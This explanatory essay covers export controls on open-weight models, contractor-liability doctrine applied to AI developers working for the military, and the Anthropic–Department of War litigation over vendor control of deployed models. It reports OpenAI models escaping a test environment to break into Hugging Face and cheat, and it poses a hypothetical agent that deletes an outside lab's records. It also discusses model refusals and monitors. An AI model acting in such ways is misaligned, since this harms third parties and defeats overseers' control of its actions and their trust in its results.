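Putting Moonshot on the Entity List could make it harder for the company to buy American technology for its next model. The list restricts what exporters send to a company, so listing Moonshot would not by itself stop Americans from downloading its models or remove copies they already had. Sanctions could forbid more kinds of dealing, but they could not remove those copies either. The measure China was reportedly considering would apply before the developer publishes the weights, which is the only point when controlling distribution is still practical.

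Uren argues against an outright American ban on foreign open-weight models, and gives an example from the same month. During a security test, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with AI, the leading hosted models refused to process the attackers' commands because they could not distinguish a victim's request from an attacker's. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. The model helped reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and no sensitive data left the company.

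An attacker could use the same model just as freely. Uren also cites research from May showing that people can quickly strip the safeguards from open-weight models. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, withdrawing a hosted model keeps its abilities away from foreigners for less than a year. That delay may be worthwhile if defenders use it to fix the flaws the model can find.

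Cutting off foreign customers may also encourage them to choose models that nobody can withdraw. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the June order showed allies they could lose a leading model overnight, and that other countries may therefore rely more on open weights. They would have to run the models themselves to be fully protected from a cutoff. A Canadian firm that rents Kimi from an American cloud company still depends on a host that can close its account, and the Commerce Department could send that host a letter too.

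## When does a government's authority protect the contractor that acts for it?

An AI developer can work for the US military without an arms-export licence, but people harmed by that work may still sue it. The developer will probably argue that it only did what the government asked. If a court accepts that defence, the people harmed may have no one else to sue, because the federal government is immune from many such suits. US courts accept the defence mainly when a contractor carries out work that the government validly ordered, or supplies equipment whose design the government approved. Two Supreme Court decisions in 2026 made clear that the defence is narrower in both situations than contractors had hoped.

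### Doing what the government ordered

The older protection comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A construction company had built dikes in the Missouri River under a federal contract to improve navigation. The dikes pushed the current towards the Nebraska shore, where it carried away about 95 acres of farmland. The Court held that the company did not have to compensate the landowners, because Congress had the power to authorise the project and the company had done what the government directed. A contractor loses this protection if it exceeds its authority or if the government had no power to authorise the work.

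If the erosion amounted to a taking of the landowners' property, the government owed them compensation, which they could claim in a special federal court. Someone injured by a careless contractor often has no comparable claim against the government.

In *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal*, decided on February 25, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the view that this protection, which contractors tend to call "derivative sovereign immunity", is a form of the government's own immunity. GEO runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado for the federal government. A former detainee sued over two policies. One required detainees to clean the common areas without pay or face up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. Under the other, GEO paid detainees $1 a day for other work. GEO said its contract authorised both policies. The trial judge found that GEO had devised them itself, and GEO tried to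 appeal before trial.

All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the contractor could not appeal before trial. An immunity is a right not to stand trial, so a defendant who is refused one needs to appeal at once. *Yearsley*, however, protects only a contractor that acted lawfully, under valid authority and within its limits. The Court therefore classified it as a defence on the merits, which an appeals court can review after the trial. The federal government had supported the detainee on this point. Justice Alito reached the same result for a different reason, which was that making contractors wait would not, in his view, harm any public interest important enough to justify an early appeal.

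A developer can still win on *Yearsley* before trial if the judge accepts the defence. If the judge rejects it, the developer may have to hand over its logs, send its engineers to testify and go through a trial before an appeals court reviews that decision. Some developers with a good defence will probably settle instead.

### Approving a design

A contractor can also defend itself by showing that the government chose the feature that caused the harm. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine copilot, survived a helicopter crash off the coast of Virginia in 1983 but could not get out and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was useless under water because it opened outward against the pressure. A jury awarded him $725,000. But the government's specifications required that kind of hatch,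 so the manufacturer could not obey both its contract and a state-law duty to fit a different one.

The Court held, by five votes to four, that state law can give way in such a conflict. It drew on the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence but not over officials' policy judgments. Choosing a design for military equipment involves such judgments, for example how much safety to give up for effectiveness in combat. If juries could make manufacturers pay for those judgments, manufacturers would raise their prices and the government would bear the cost.

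The defence has three conditions. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have met them, and the supplier must have warned the government of any dangers the supplier knew about and the government did not. The first two conditions ensure that an official considered the design feature at issue. The Court added the duty to warn because a supplier might otherwise keep quiet about a risk to save its contract. The defence applies whether the person suing is a soldier or a civilian. In the Court's view, people living near an airfield cannot use state tort law to challenge the noise of engines the government ordered for its fighter jets.

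Two hypothetical examples in the opinion show when the defence does not apply and an injured person can sue the manufacturer. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, a state can still require the manufacturer to include a safety feature, because the manufacturer can include it and still deliver the promised cooling. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number, and their hatches happen to open outward, the government has no significant interest in how they open.

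### Fluor and the Bagram bombing

Some lower courts gave contractors in war zones much broader protection. In *Saleh v. Titan Corp.* (2009), a case about abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., barred tort claims against contractors for their part in combat activities under military command. It reasoned from another part of the Federal Tort Claims Act, which keeps the government immune from claims arising out of combat. The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia, the Carolinas and nearby states, adopted the same rule, known as "battlefield preemption". In its view, any state tort claim about combat activities conflicted with federal policy, even if the contractor had disobeyed the military.

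The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* on April 22, 2026. The case arose from an attack on Veterans Day 2016 at Bagram Airfield, then the largest US base in Afghanistan. Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative, worked in a vehicle yard there for a subcontractor of Fluor, which handled the base's logistics. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, saw him walking towards a holiday race and tried to question him. Nayeb detonated a suicide vest, killing five people and wounding 17. Hencely suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries and is permanently disabled. The Army concluded that he had probably prevented a far worse attack.

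The military was partly responsible for Nayeb's presence. Under its "Afghan First" policy, it required contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible, and it cleared him for work although it knew he had been involved with the Taliban. But it also required Fluor to supervise him, and to escort him and keep him in constant view whenever he left his work site.

Army investigators found that Fluor had supervised Nayeb badly. Its supervisors did not properly understand who was responsible for him. He slept on the job and disappeared from his work area. Either was grounds for firing him, but Fluor did not discipline him adequately. It let him check out tools that he did not need for his work, and he used them to build the bomb. Fluor relied on a sign-out system run by another Afghan employee instead of escorting him to the exit at the end of his shifts. On the day of the attack, he went undetected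 for nearly an hour. The investigators called Fluor's complacency and lack of reasonable supervision the primary contributing factor.

Hencely sued Fluor under South Carolina law, claiming it was negligent in supervising Nayeb, keeping him employed and letting him have the tools. The lower courts held that battlefield preemption barred the claims. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, compared Fluor's contract to the one for the air conditioner. The Army had told Fluor to hire Afghans and provide logistics, but it had not told Fluor to let Nayeb walk around alone, so Fluor could have obeyed both the Army and state law. A claim conflicts with the military's authority only if it challenges something that can fairly be treated as the military's own conduct or decision. The majority also rejected the government's proposed compromise, which would have protected contractors in combat as long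 as they acted within the scope of their contracts.

Thomas also denied that the Constitution by itself keeps tort law out of war zones. In 1804 the Court had held a navy captain liable for seizing a Danish ship during a conflict with France. The captain was following orders, but the orders went beyond what Congress had allowed. In 2008 the Defense Department also told contractors not to expect the government's sovereignty to protect them from liability for their own actions. Congress can grant wider protection, and has done so for contractors in the atomic weapons testing programme.

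The Court assumed, as the Fourth Circuit had, that Fluor had departed from its instructions, and sent the case back without finding Fluor negligent. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the decision also overturns the tests used by the federal appeals courts in Washington, D.C., and Philadelphia. Congress could now restore broad protection, limit it to contractors who follow specific orders, or rule it out.

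Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh, dissented without defending the Fourth Circuit's rule. He argued that only the federal government may wage war, so state tort law may not interfere with how it does so. He expected a trial to interfere because Fluor planned to blame the military. Fluor's lawyers could question commanders about why they had cleared a former Taliban member, and jurors might judge a policy that accepted some danger to stabilise Afghanistan. Alito also worried that a trial might disclose sensitive documents, and that a South Carolina court would have to work out the Afghan law of 2016.

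These problems are real, but most would come from Fluor's defence. Hencely's claim rests on duties that the Army imposed and that Fluor allegedly neglected, so enforcing it supports the Army's decisions. The dissent is more persuasive about shared blame. Under South Carolina law, Fluor might have to pay all of Hencely's compensation even if the military was also at fault, because the military is immune.

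### Who controlled the interrogators at Abu Ghraib?

The Army found that Fluor had failed to carry out its written duties. Responsibility is harder to assign when a contract places a company's staff under military command but officers do not supervise them. This was the central difficulty in a long case about Abu Ghraib, which the contractor eventually won for an unrelated reason.

In 2003 the US military was short of interrogators at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, so it hired some from CACI, a Virginia company. The contract documents, organisation charts and Army memoranda all placed them under military command. But according to the Fourth Circuit's *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), later evidence showed a "command vacuum". Officers did not supervise the interrogators adequately, and CACI's employees gave military police instructions about interrogation tactics. Between October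 and December 2003, military police abused three Iraqi detainees, including through sexual assault, forced nudity and attacks by dogs. CACI's headquarters received reports of abuse that October and did nothing to stop it.

The detainees sued in 2008. Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* reports that they began with 20 claims, two of which reached the final jury. They alleged that CACI's interrogators had conspired with military police to "soften up" prisoners for questioning, not that the interrogators had physically abused them. A first trial in 2024 ended without a verdict. Later that year, a second jury found that CACI had conspired in both torture and cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment, and awarded each of the three detainees $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages.

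CACI appealed, and on March 12, 2026, the Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict by two votes to one. It rejected CACI's *Yearsley* argument because CACI had not shown that the government authorised the specific conduct at issue, and general authority for the interrogation mission was not enough. CACI also argued that judges should not review military decisions. The court answered that judges may have to avoid ruling on whether a military decision was reasonable, but they can rule on whether it was lawful, and that no commander can make torture lawful.

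CACI's other main defence was that its interrogators were "borrowed servants" whom it had lent to the Army. If an employer lends an employee to someone else who takes control of the work, liability for the employee's torts can pass to the borrower. While deliberating, the jurors asked whether control meant "full control or some control". The judge told them to decide whether the Army alone, or both the Army and CACI, had the power to control the interrogation work when the abuse occurred. The jurors rejected the defence.

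Courts applying this doctrine ask which employer was better placed to prevent the injury. They consider who screened and trained the workers, how long the loan lasted and whether the workers belonged to a team that the borrower closely directed. Some of these factors favoured CACI. Its contract put the interrogators under the "direction and control" of the military unit, and they worked in mixed "Tiger Teams" that reported to a soldier.

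There was also plenty of evidence that CACI had kept control. Dan Porvaznik, its manager at the prison, reviewed the interrogators' qualifications, observed many interrogations and sometimes read interrogation plans and reports. He testified that he would have stopped any physical abuse he saw. A colleague understood that Porvaznik reported mainly to a CACI employee in Virginia. An Army general investigated and found that Porvaznik's assistant had allowed or instructed military police to "set conditions" for interrogations, and clearly knew that this meant physical abuse.

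The Fourth Circuit held only that the jury had enough evidence to reject CACI's defence, and did not decide for itself who had controlled the interrogators. It noted that courts sometimes hold both employers liable when both had control. In an analysis on Chambers, the law firm Fluet advised contractors to compare their official command structures with what their staff actually do. If CACI had done this in October 2003, when the reports of abuse reached its headquarters, it might have seen that its staff were giving instructions to soldiers.

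### After the August reversal

CACI asked for a rehearing, and on August 28 the Fourth Circuit vacated its March opinion and ordered the case dismissed. In the meantime, *Cisco* had abolished the right to sue that the detainees relied on. They tried to save their claims by comparing CACI to pirates, since piracy is one of the few wrongs for which *Cisco* left open a possible claim. According to Transnational Litigation Blog, they argued that CACI had pursued profit through acts of cruelty, without a sovereign's authorisation and outside any foreign sovereign's jurisdiction. The judges were not persuaded, and their short order did not reconsider the evidence about control.

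The March opinion is no longer binding precedent because it was vacated. Lawyers can still cite it to show how two appeals judges analysed the evidence, and another court may find that analysis persuasive.

Much of the reasoning also has support elsewhere. In 2016, in an earlier appeal in the same case, the Fourth Circuit told the trial judge to look at who actually controlled the interrogators, not just at the formal arrangements. That ruling concerned whether courts could hear the case at all, and the August order did not vacate it. The borrowed-servant rules come from older decisions and the Restatement of Agency. *Menocal* and *Hencely* confirm that a contractor needs authority for what it actually did. But the Fourth Circuit's application of these rules to CACI no longer has force, so there is no binding ruling that supervision like Porvaznik's is enough to defeat a borrowed-servant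 defence.

The detainees had dropped their state-law claims years before April, when *Hencely* rejected the rule that the court in *Saleh* had used to dismiss similar claims by other Abu Ghraib prisoners. The August dismissal does not itself bar a new suit, but after more than 20 years the time limits would probably be a serious obstacle.

The detainees could not use the Alien Tort Statute against the US government itself, which is immune unless it consents to be sued. International law treats a state's responsibility separately. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for what people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. If it has given a company governmental powers, such as running a prison, it can be responsible even when the company exceeds its instructions. A contractor that disobeys can therefore lose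 its protection in a US court while the state remains responsible under international law. The Montreux Document, a non-binding 2008 text that grew out of a Swiss and Red Cross initiative, applies these principles to private military and security companies. It says that hiring such a company does not by itself make a state responsible for everything the company does, but that a state cannot escape its own duties under the law of war by hiring one. The company's staff must also obey that law. Neither text gives an injured person a right to sue in an American court.

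### A developer working for the Army

None of these decisions involved AI, so applying them to developers requires inference. Suppose the US Army hires a developer to test a military hospital's computer network. As in the earlier example, the developer's agent logs in to an outside laboratory's computers and deletes its records. The laboratory then sues the developer under state law.

If the Army asked only for a list of security holes, the developer is in much the same position as the air-conditioner manufacturer. It could have restricted the agent to the hospital's network and still delivered the list, so state law does not conflict with the contract. When a government customer specifies a result and leaves the method open, the developer can therefore usually be held liable for the method. This is awkward for companies that sell agents, because customers buy them largely to avoid specifying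 the steps.

If the Army had told the developer to keep the agent on the hospital's network, the case would be closer to Fluor's. The login would be outside the developer's authority, and the Army's approval of the test as a whole would not protect it. Even without that protection, the developer would be liable only if the laboratory proved negligence, and an agent can go beyond its limits even when its developer took reasonable care. Investigators could point to supervisors at Fluor who had neglected particular duties, but there may be no one at the developer who did so.

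The developer has a much better defence if the Army made the choice that led to the harm. Suppose the developer proposed that a person approve every login and warned that the agent sometimes strayed onto other networks, but the Army overruled it because it wanted a faster test. If the laboratory argues that a careful developer would have required approval, the developer can answer that the Army rejected that safeguard. The developer could rely on *Yearsley*, or on the reasoning in *Boyle*, though *Boyle* concerned equipment, not services. It would still have to show that an official had actually considered the point, and a signature on a long technical document may not be enough. The Army's instructions also would not protect the developer if the Army had no power to give them, for example if it had ordered an illegal break-in.

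A developer that sells the Army the same model it sells to everyone else will get little help from *Boyle*. Ordering a model by name is like ordering a helicopter by model number, and the Army did not choose the behaviors that training produced in the model. A developer that builds a version to the Army's requirements has a better chance of protection, but only for the features that the Army specified.

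Even then, it is hard to say what counts as a reasonably precise specification for an AI model. A drawing of a hatch shows which way it opens, but nobody can write down how a model will respond to every input. The parties can specify the agent's tools and permissions, the steps that need approval and the tests the model must pass, so the defence is likely to be strongest for those.

The duty to warn also works less well for AI than for helicopters. It covers only dangers that the supplier knows about, and developers often learn of a model's faults by testing for them, so a developer that tests thoroughly has more to disclose than one that barely tests. The Court in *Boyle* wanted to avoid rewarding suppliers for withholding known dangers, but its rule could reward them for not testing. The Army can reduce this problem by making tests a condition of the contract.

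If soldiers use the model through an API or on the Army's own computers, they may choose the method as well as the target. The developer then has less need of the *Yearsley* defense, because it did not carry out the intrusion. The laboratory would have to blame the model's design or the developer's warnings. How much control a developer keeps under the Pentagon's AI contracts depends on their terms and on the network the model runs on.

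If its engineers work alongside the soldiers, the developer could argue that the Army had borrowed them. That argument will be weak if the engineers still report to the company and the company reviews their work, as CACI's manager did. The doctrine cannot cover the agent itself, since software is not an employee. A developer that only publishes a model's weights may have no contract with the Army. It would then have no instructions to rely on and would need an ordinary tort defence.

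### The argument from military necessity

Alito's concerns apply to AI with some force. A commander defending a network may need an agent to respond within seconds, too quickly for a person to approve each step. A developer that fears lawsuits might slow the agent down or make it refuse, and that caution could harm soldiers. Retired officers similarly warned in *Hencely* that contractors would have to balance a commander's needs against what a jury might decide years later. On this view, leaving the method to the agent is itself a military decision, much like letting Afghans work at Bagram, and jurors should not second-guess it.

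The majority's approach can accommodate part of this argument. If the Army hears the developer's warning and decides to accept the risk of a fast, unsupervised agent, a lawsuit attacking that choice challenges the Army's own decision. Silence in the contract is not enough to show that the Army made such a decision. That seems reasonable, because otherwise a developer could claim the government's protection for risks that no official had considered.

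This protection works less well in an emergency, when officers may give vague or spoken orders. A developer that followed such an order might struggle to prove later what the Army had told it to do, especially if the records were classified. CACI faced a similar problem. The government withheld interrogators' names and detailed interrogation plans as state secrets, and some witnesses testified by telephone under pseudonyms. In March the Fourth Circuit accepted that this had disadvantaged CACI but did not think it required dismissal. Congress could protect developers that act on urgent military orders, as it has protected contractors in atomic weapons tests, and could use public funds to compensate the people they harm.

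## Who controls an AI model inside a military network?

Two AI developers have supplied models for classified US military work on different terms. Anthropic delivered Claude Gov, a version of its Claude model, and afterwards could not monitor or stop its use. OpenAI says that under its February 2026 agreement it runs the safeguards itself and has staff working alongside the military. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, signed with OpenAI and excluded Anthropic as a security risk. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the department could exclude Anthropic, partly because they considered different kinds of control.

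### Claude Gov

The best evidence on Claude Gov comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out facts that the government mostly did not dispute. The Department had been using Claude Gov since March 2025, through platforms belonging to Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's part in a deployment ended when it handed the model to the Department or a main contractor.

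The installed copy does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot access it to alter it or shut it down. To update it, the company has to train a new model instead of sending a patch as ordinary software firms do. The Department and its cloud providers test the new model before they approve it for use. Anthropic also cannot read what military users ask.

Anthropic's systems monitor the commercial version of Claude for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that gives each request a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything.

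Anthropic's remaining means of control was its usage policy. By January 2026 the policy for military work was looser than the commercial one, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model might identify a target, decide to attack and launch the weapon itself. Lin found that these bans were purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic would have learned of any violation by the military only from someone else.

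A developer in this position still shapes the model before delivery. Anthropic trains Claude to weigh helpfulness against harm and to decline some tasks, and any such tendency in the delivered copy persists inside the network. The appeals court later treated this kind of control as the problem.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes how the company stays involved after delivery. The models run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices", computers in the field such as one inside a drone. OpenAI has "full discretion" over its safety stack, its term for the safeguards around the model, and says it can run and update classifiers to verify that the military respects its limits. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". The company also says it could end the contract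 if the government broke the terms.

OpenAI contrasts this with rivals that relied mainly on usage policies for national security work. Lin's findings suggest the comparison is fair for Anthropic's two bans.

The table sets both designs against the six powers that distinguish a developer-operated service, API access and released weights.

| Power | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement, as OpenAI describes it |
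|---|---|---|
| Who runs the computation | The Department, its contractors or their cloud providers | A cloud host that the announcement does not name; OpenAI runs the safeguards |
| Who chooses the goal or target | The Department | The Department |
| Who chooses the means | The Department and its contractors, within whatever limits training left in the model | Mostly the Department, with help from OpenAI's engineers and within its safeguards |
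| Who can see the use | The Department and possibly its hosts, but not Anthropic | The Department, and OpenAI at least in part, through classifiers and cleared staff |
| Who can change the model | Anthropic can only train a replacement, which the Department may decline to install | OpenAI can update the classifiers and says its researchers will help improve the systems |
| Who can stop it | The Department or its hosts, but not Anthropic | The Department; OpenAI through its safeguards, or by ending the contract after a breach |

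OpenAI's design looks much more like operating a capability, but the Department's own people direct the work, so it is not a full developer-operated service. It is probably better described as API access with unusually close support. That would change if OpenAI's engineers began writing the instructions and choosing an agent's tools.

Claude Gov is closer to a model with released weights. Its weights stay secret, and only the Department and its partners have copies, but Anthropic has about as little power over the model inside the network as Meta has over a downloaded copy of Llama. When the Commerce Department issued its export order in June 2026, Anthropic switched off the two models it hosted, but it could not have switched off Claude Gov.

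The evidence is stronger for the Anthropic column than for the OpenAI column. Anthropic put its account before a court, and the government did not rebut it. OpenAI gave its account in an announcement defending a controversial deal. The announcement leaves gaps, such as whether OpenAI could cut off the military immediately or would first have to go through a contract dispute.

### How far do OpenAI's terms bind the military?

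OpenAI has published only some of the contract's language. The Department may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Department also may not use it for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", a phrase the contract ties to the Fourth Amendment and existing surveillance laws.

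On March 2, OpenAI announced further wording for its agreement with the Department. The Department may not intentionally use the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". It accepts that this rules out "deliberate tracking", including tracking that uses personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies within the Department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use the system.

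The weapons term forbids only what the law or the Department's own policy already reserves for a human, and the Department can rewrite its policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this, because it dates one directive on autonomous weapons, from January 2023, but gives no date for "Department policy" or "applicable law". An unpublished clause may tie those to their current versions.

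OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which a cloud-only contract does not allow. This argument is sound for a drone that has lost contact with its base. But a drone with a working data link could take its instructions from a model in the cloud, so the contract term and the classifiers still matter.

The March wording on surveillance is stronger because it covers data that agencies buy as well as data they collect themselves. But it applies only to intentional surveillance. In its own negotiations, Anthropic had warned that a model might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

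Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was harsher. According to a press report that Lin describes, he told employees in a memo that the safety layer in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater" and that much of the messaging around it was "just straight up lies". He was writing about a competitor on the day Anthropic lost the government's business, so the memo is poor evidence of what the safeguards do.

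A better criticism comes from two civil liberties groups, which argued in a brief supporting Anthropic that existing law does not adequately protect people against surveillance with AI (ACLU and CDT, 2026). The brief did not concern OpenAI's contract, but if the groups are right, a promise to follow existing law has the same gaps as the law.

OpenAI's protection therefore depends more on its safeguards and staff than on its contract, but the safeguards and staff also have limits. If an analyst asks the model to rank buildings by military importance, a classifier can process the request, but it cannot determine whether a person will check the ranking before anyone fires at the buildings.

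### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the Department's own platforms. The Department wanted Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

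On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the company's concerns were "understandable", but that the Department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

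Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its agreement the same day.

The formal designations followed on March 3, under two procurement laws. One, which Congress passed after growing worried in 2010 about attacks on military networks, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its use. Challenges under the 2018 Act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring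 two cases.

### What Judge Lin decided

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The government's written justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government did not explain in its record how Anthropic could do this. By the time of the ruling, government lawyers had backed away from the claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

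The Department's remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that the government had actually punished the company for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment. In his memo, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two bans were in force when the Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

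Lin also held that the government should have let Anthropic respond before acting, and that the company did not meet the older law's definition of a supply chain risk. She left the Department free to choose another vendor.

### What the D.C. Circuit decided

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, focused on what Anthropic does before it delivers Claude. The company admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to stop it from doing certain tasks. According to Katsas, these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. The restrictions and the dispute left the Department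 unsure that Claude would work as intended.

Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas suggested setting aside the worry about a real-time "kill switch", because the government would still be concerned that "the model is unpredictable". On this reasoning, it matters little that Anthropic cannot access the network.

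Anthropic had argued that the 2018 Act targets hostile states and other bad actors, but the majority disagreed. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. On that reading, neither word requires a bad motive, so the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

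Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. In the passages CCIA quotes, she read the Act as aimed at "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She objected that under the majority's definition, a contractor manipulates its product merely by being willing and able to enforce contract terms that the Department finds too restrictive. Clearinghouse's online case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, wrongly says she argued that Anthropic did fit the definition.

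Henderson's reading seems more natural, because "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Kevin Frazier (2026) likewise faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to other threats. The majority can reply that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, having written "adversary" in the earlier law.

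### Do the two rulings conflict?

On the statutes, they can both be right, because the definitions differ. On the facts and the Constitution, the judges are much further apart.

Lin found little sign that Claude Gov had failed anyone. The refusals that government lawyers repeatedly cited to her occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. That agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the overseas operation began with a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Before the Department acted against Anthropic, Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to that use. But Katsas required only a risk of failure, and he gave the Department considerable deference in judging that risk.

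The judges also disagreed about motive. Katsas held that the Department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Department considered essential, not for Anthropic's views on AI regulation. The ultimatum of February 24 supports him, since Hegseth offered to drop the threat if Anthropic signed. Lin answered that signing would not have removed the supposed risk, because government lawyers had told her the Department would fear hidden changes to Claude whatever rights the contract gave it.

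Each ruling is more convincing about some of the government's actions than others. A refusal to sign a contract is a plausible reason for the Department to stop using Claude. It does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounting. Lin was reviewing that wider ban, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing the exclusion from the Department's own supply chain.

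On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) on the anonymous website Bot Mutiny. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree to the rehearing. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

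In the California case, the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit in April against a preliminary injunction that Lin had issued in March. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. An appeal against Lin's August judgment would also go to the Ninth Circuit. Unless the full D.C. Circuit intervenes, the Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work its contractors do for it.

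### When a safeguard counts as a security risk

A government may regard the control that would let a developer prevent misuse as a threat. Under the majority's definitions, OpenAI's design is arguably more exposed than Anthropic's was. If an OpenAI classifier blocks an officer's lawful request, OpenAI has declined to allow something while the system is in use, which Anthropic could never do with Claude Gov.

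The Department presumably accepts this because OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes" and so should block only what is unlawful or what the contract forbids. But a classifier will sometimes block something it shouldn't, and the published terms don't specify whose judgment then prevails. Under the 2018 Act, the head of the agency can exclude a vendor over such a block only after finding that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Courts may defer heavily to that finding, though, so a vendor's control could last only as long as the Department tolerates it.

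There is a serious case for putting the military in charge, because commanders answer to elected officials and a company's executives do not. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a think tank that backed the government, stresses the uncertainty that arises when a vendor of critical technology reserves control over lawful uses. Michael gave an example in a sworn declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the bans. A commander under missile attack can't wait for a vendor to answer the phone. The government's lawyer also told the D.C. Circuit that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

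These are good reasons for the Department to buy from somebody else. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so, and Lin agreed that it could. They are weaker reasons for treating Anthropic like a saboteur, because the Department had known about the two bans from the start, and commanders can plan around a limit only if they know about it.

Refusals that come from training are harder to plan around, because even an honest developer cannot predict, and so cannot disclose, every request a model will decline. This is the best part of Katsas's argument. But it applies to every model the Department might buy, including OpenAI's, and the Department can reduce the problem by testing models before installing them.

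Anthropic might defend the bans by arguing that it knows how its model fails. Amodei told the Department that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models, not from second-guessing military expertise. This argument is persuasive for autonomous weapons, where a model's reliability is a technical question, but less so for surveillance, where Anthropic's main complaint was that the law was out of date. Congress could update the law, but until it does, Anthropic is asking the military to accept a limit that no legislature has approved.

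Both cases were about whether the government could exclude a supplier, and neither court decided what a developer owes to people harmed by the military's use of its model. The facts would still matter in a later lawsuit. Suppose analysts use a model to identify enemy buildings, it mislabels a hospital, and the military bombs it. If the model was Claude Gov, Anthropic never saw the request and could not have stopped the strike. The victims would have to base their claim on the model's training, testing or warnings. Anthropic could respond by citing Amodei's emails about reliability, which might also support a contractor's defence.

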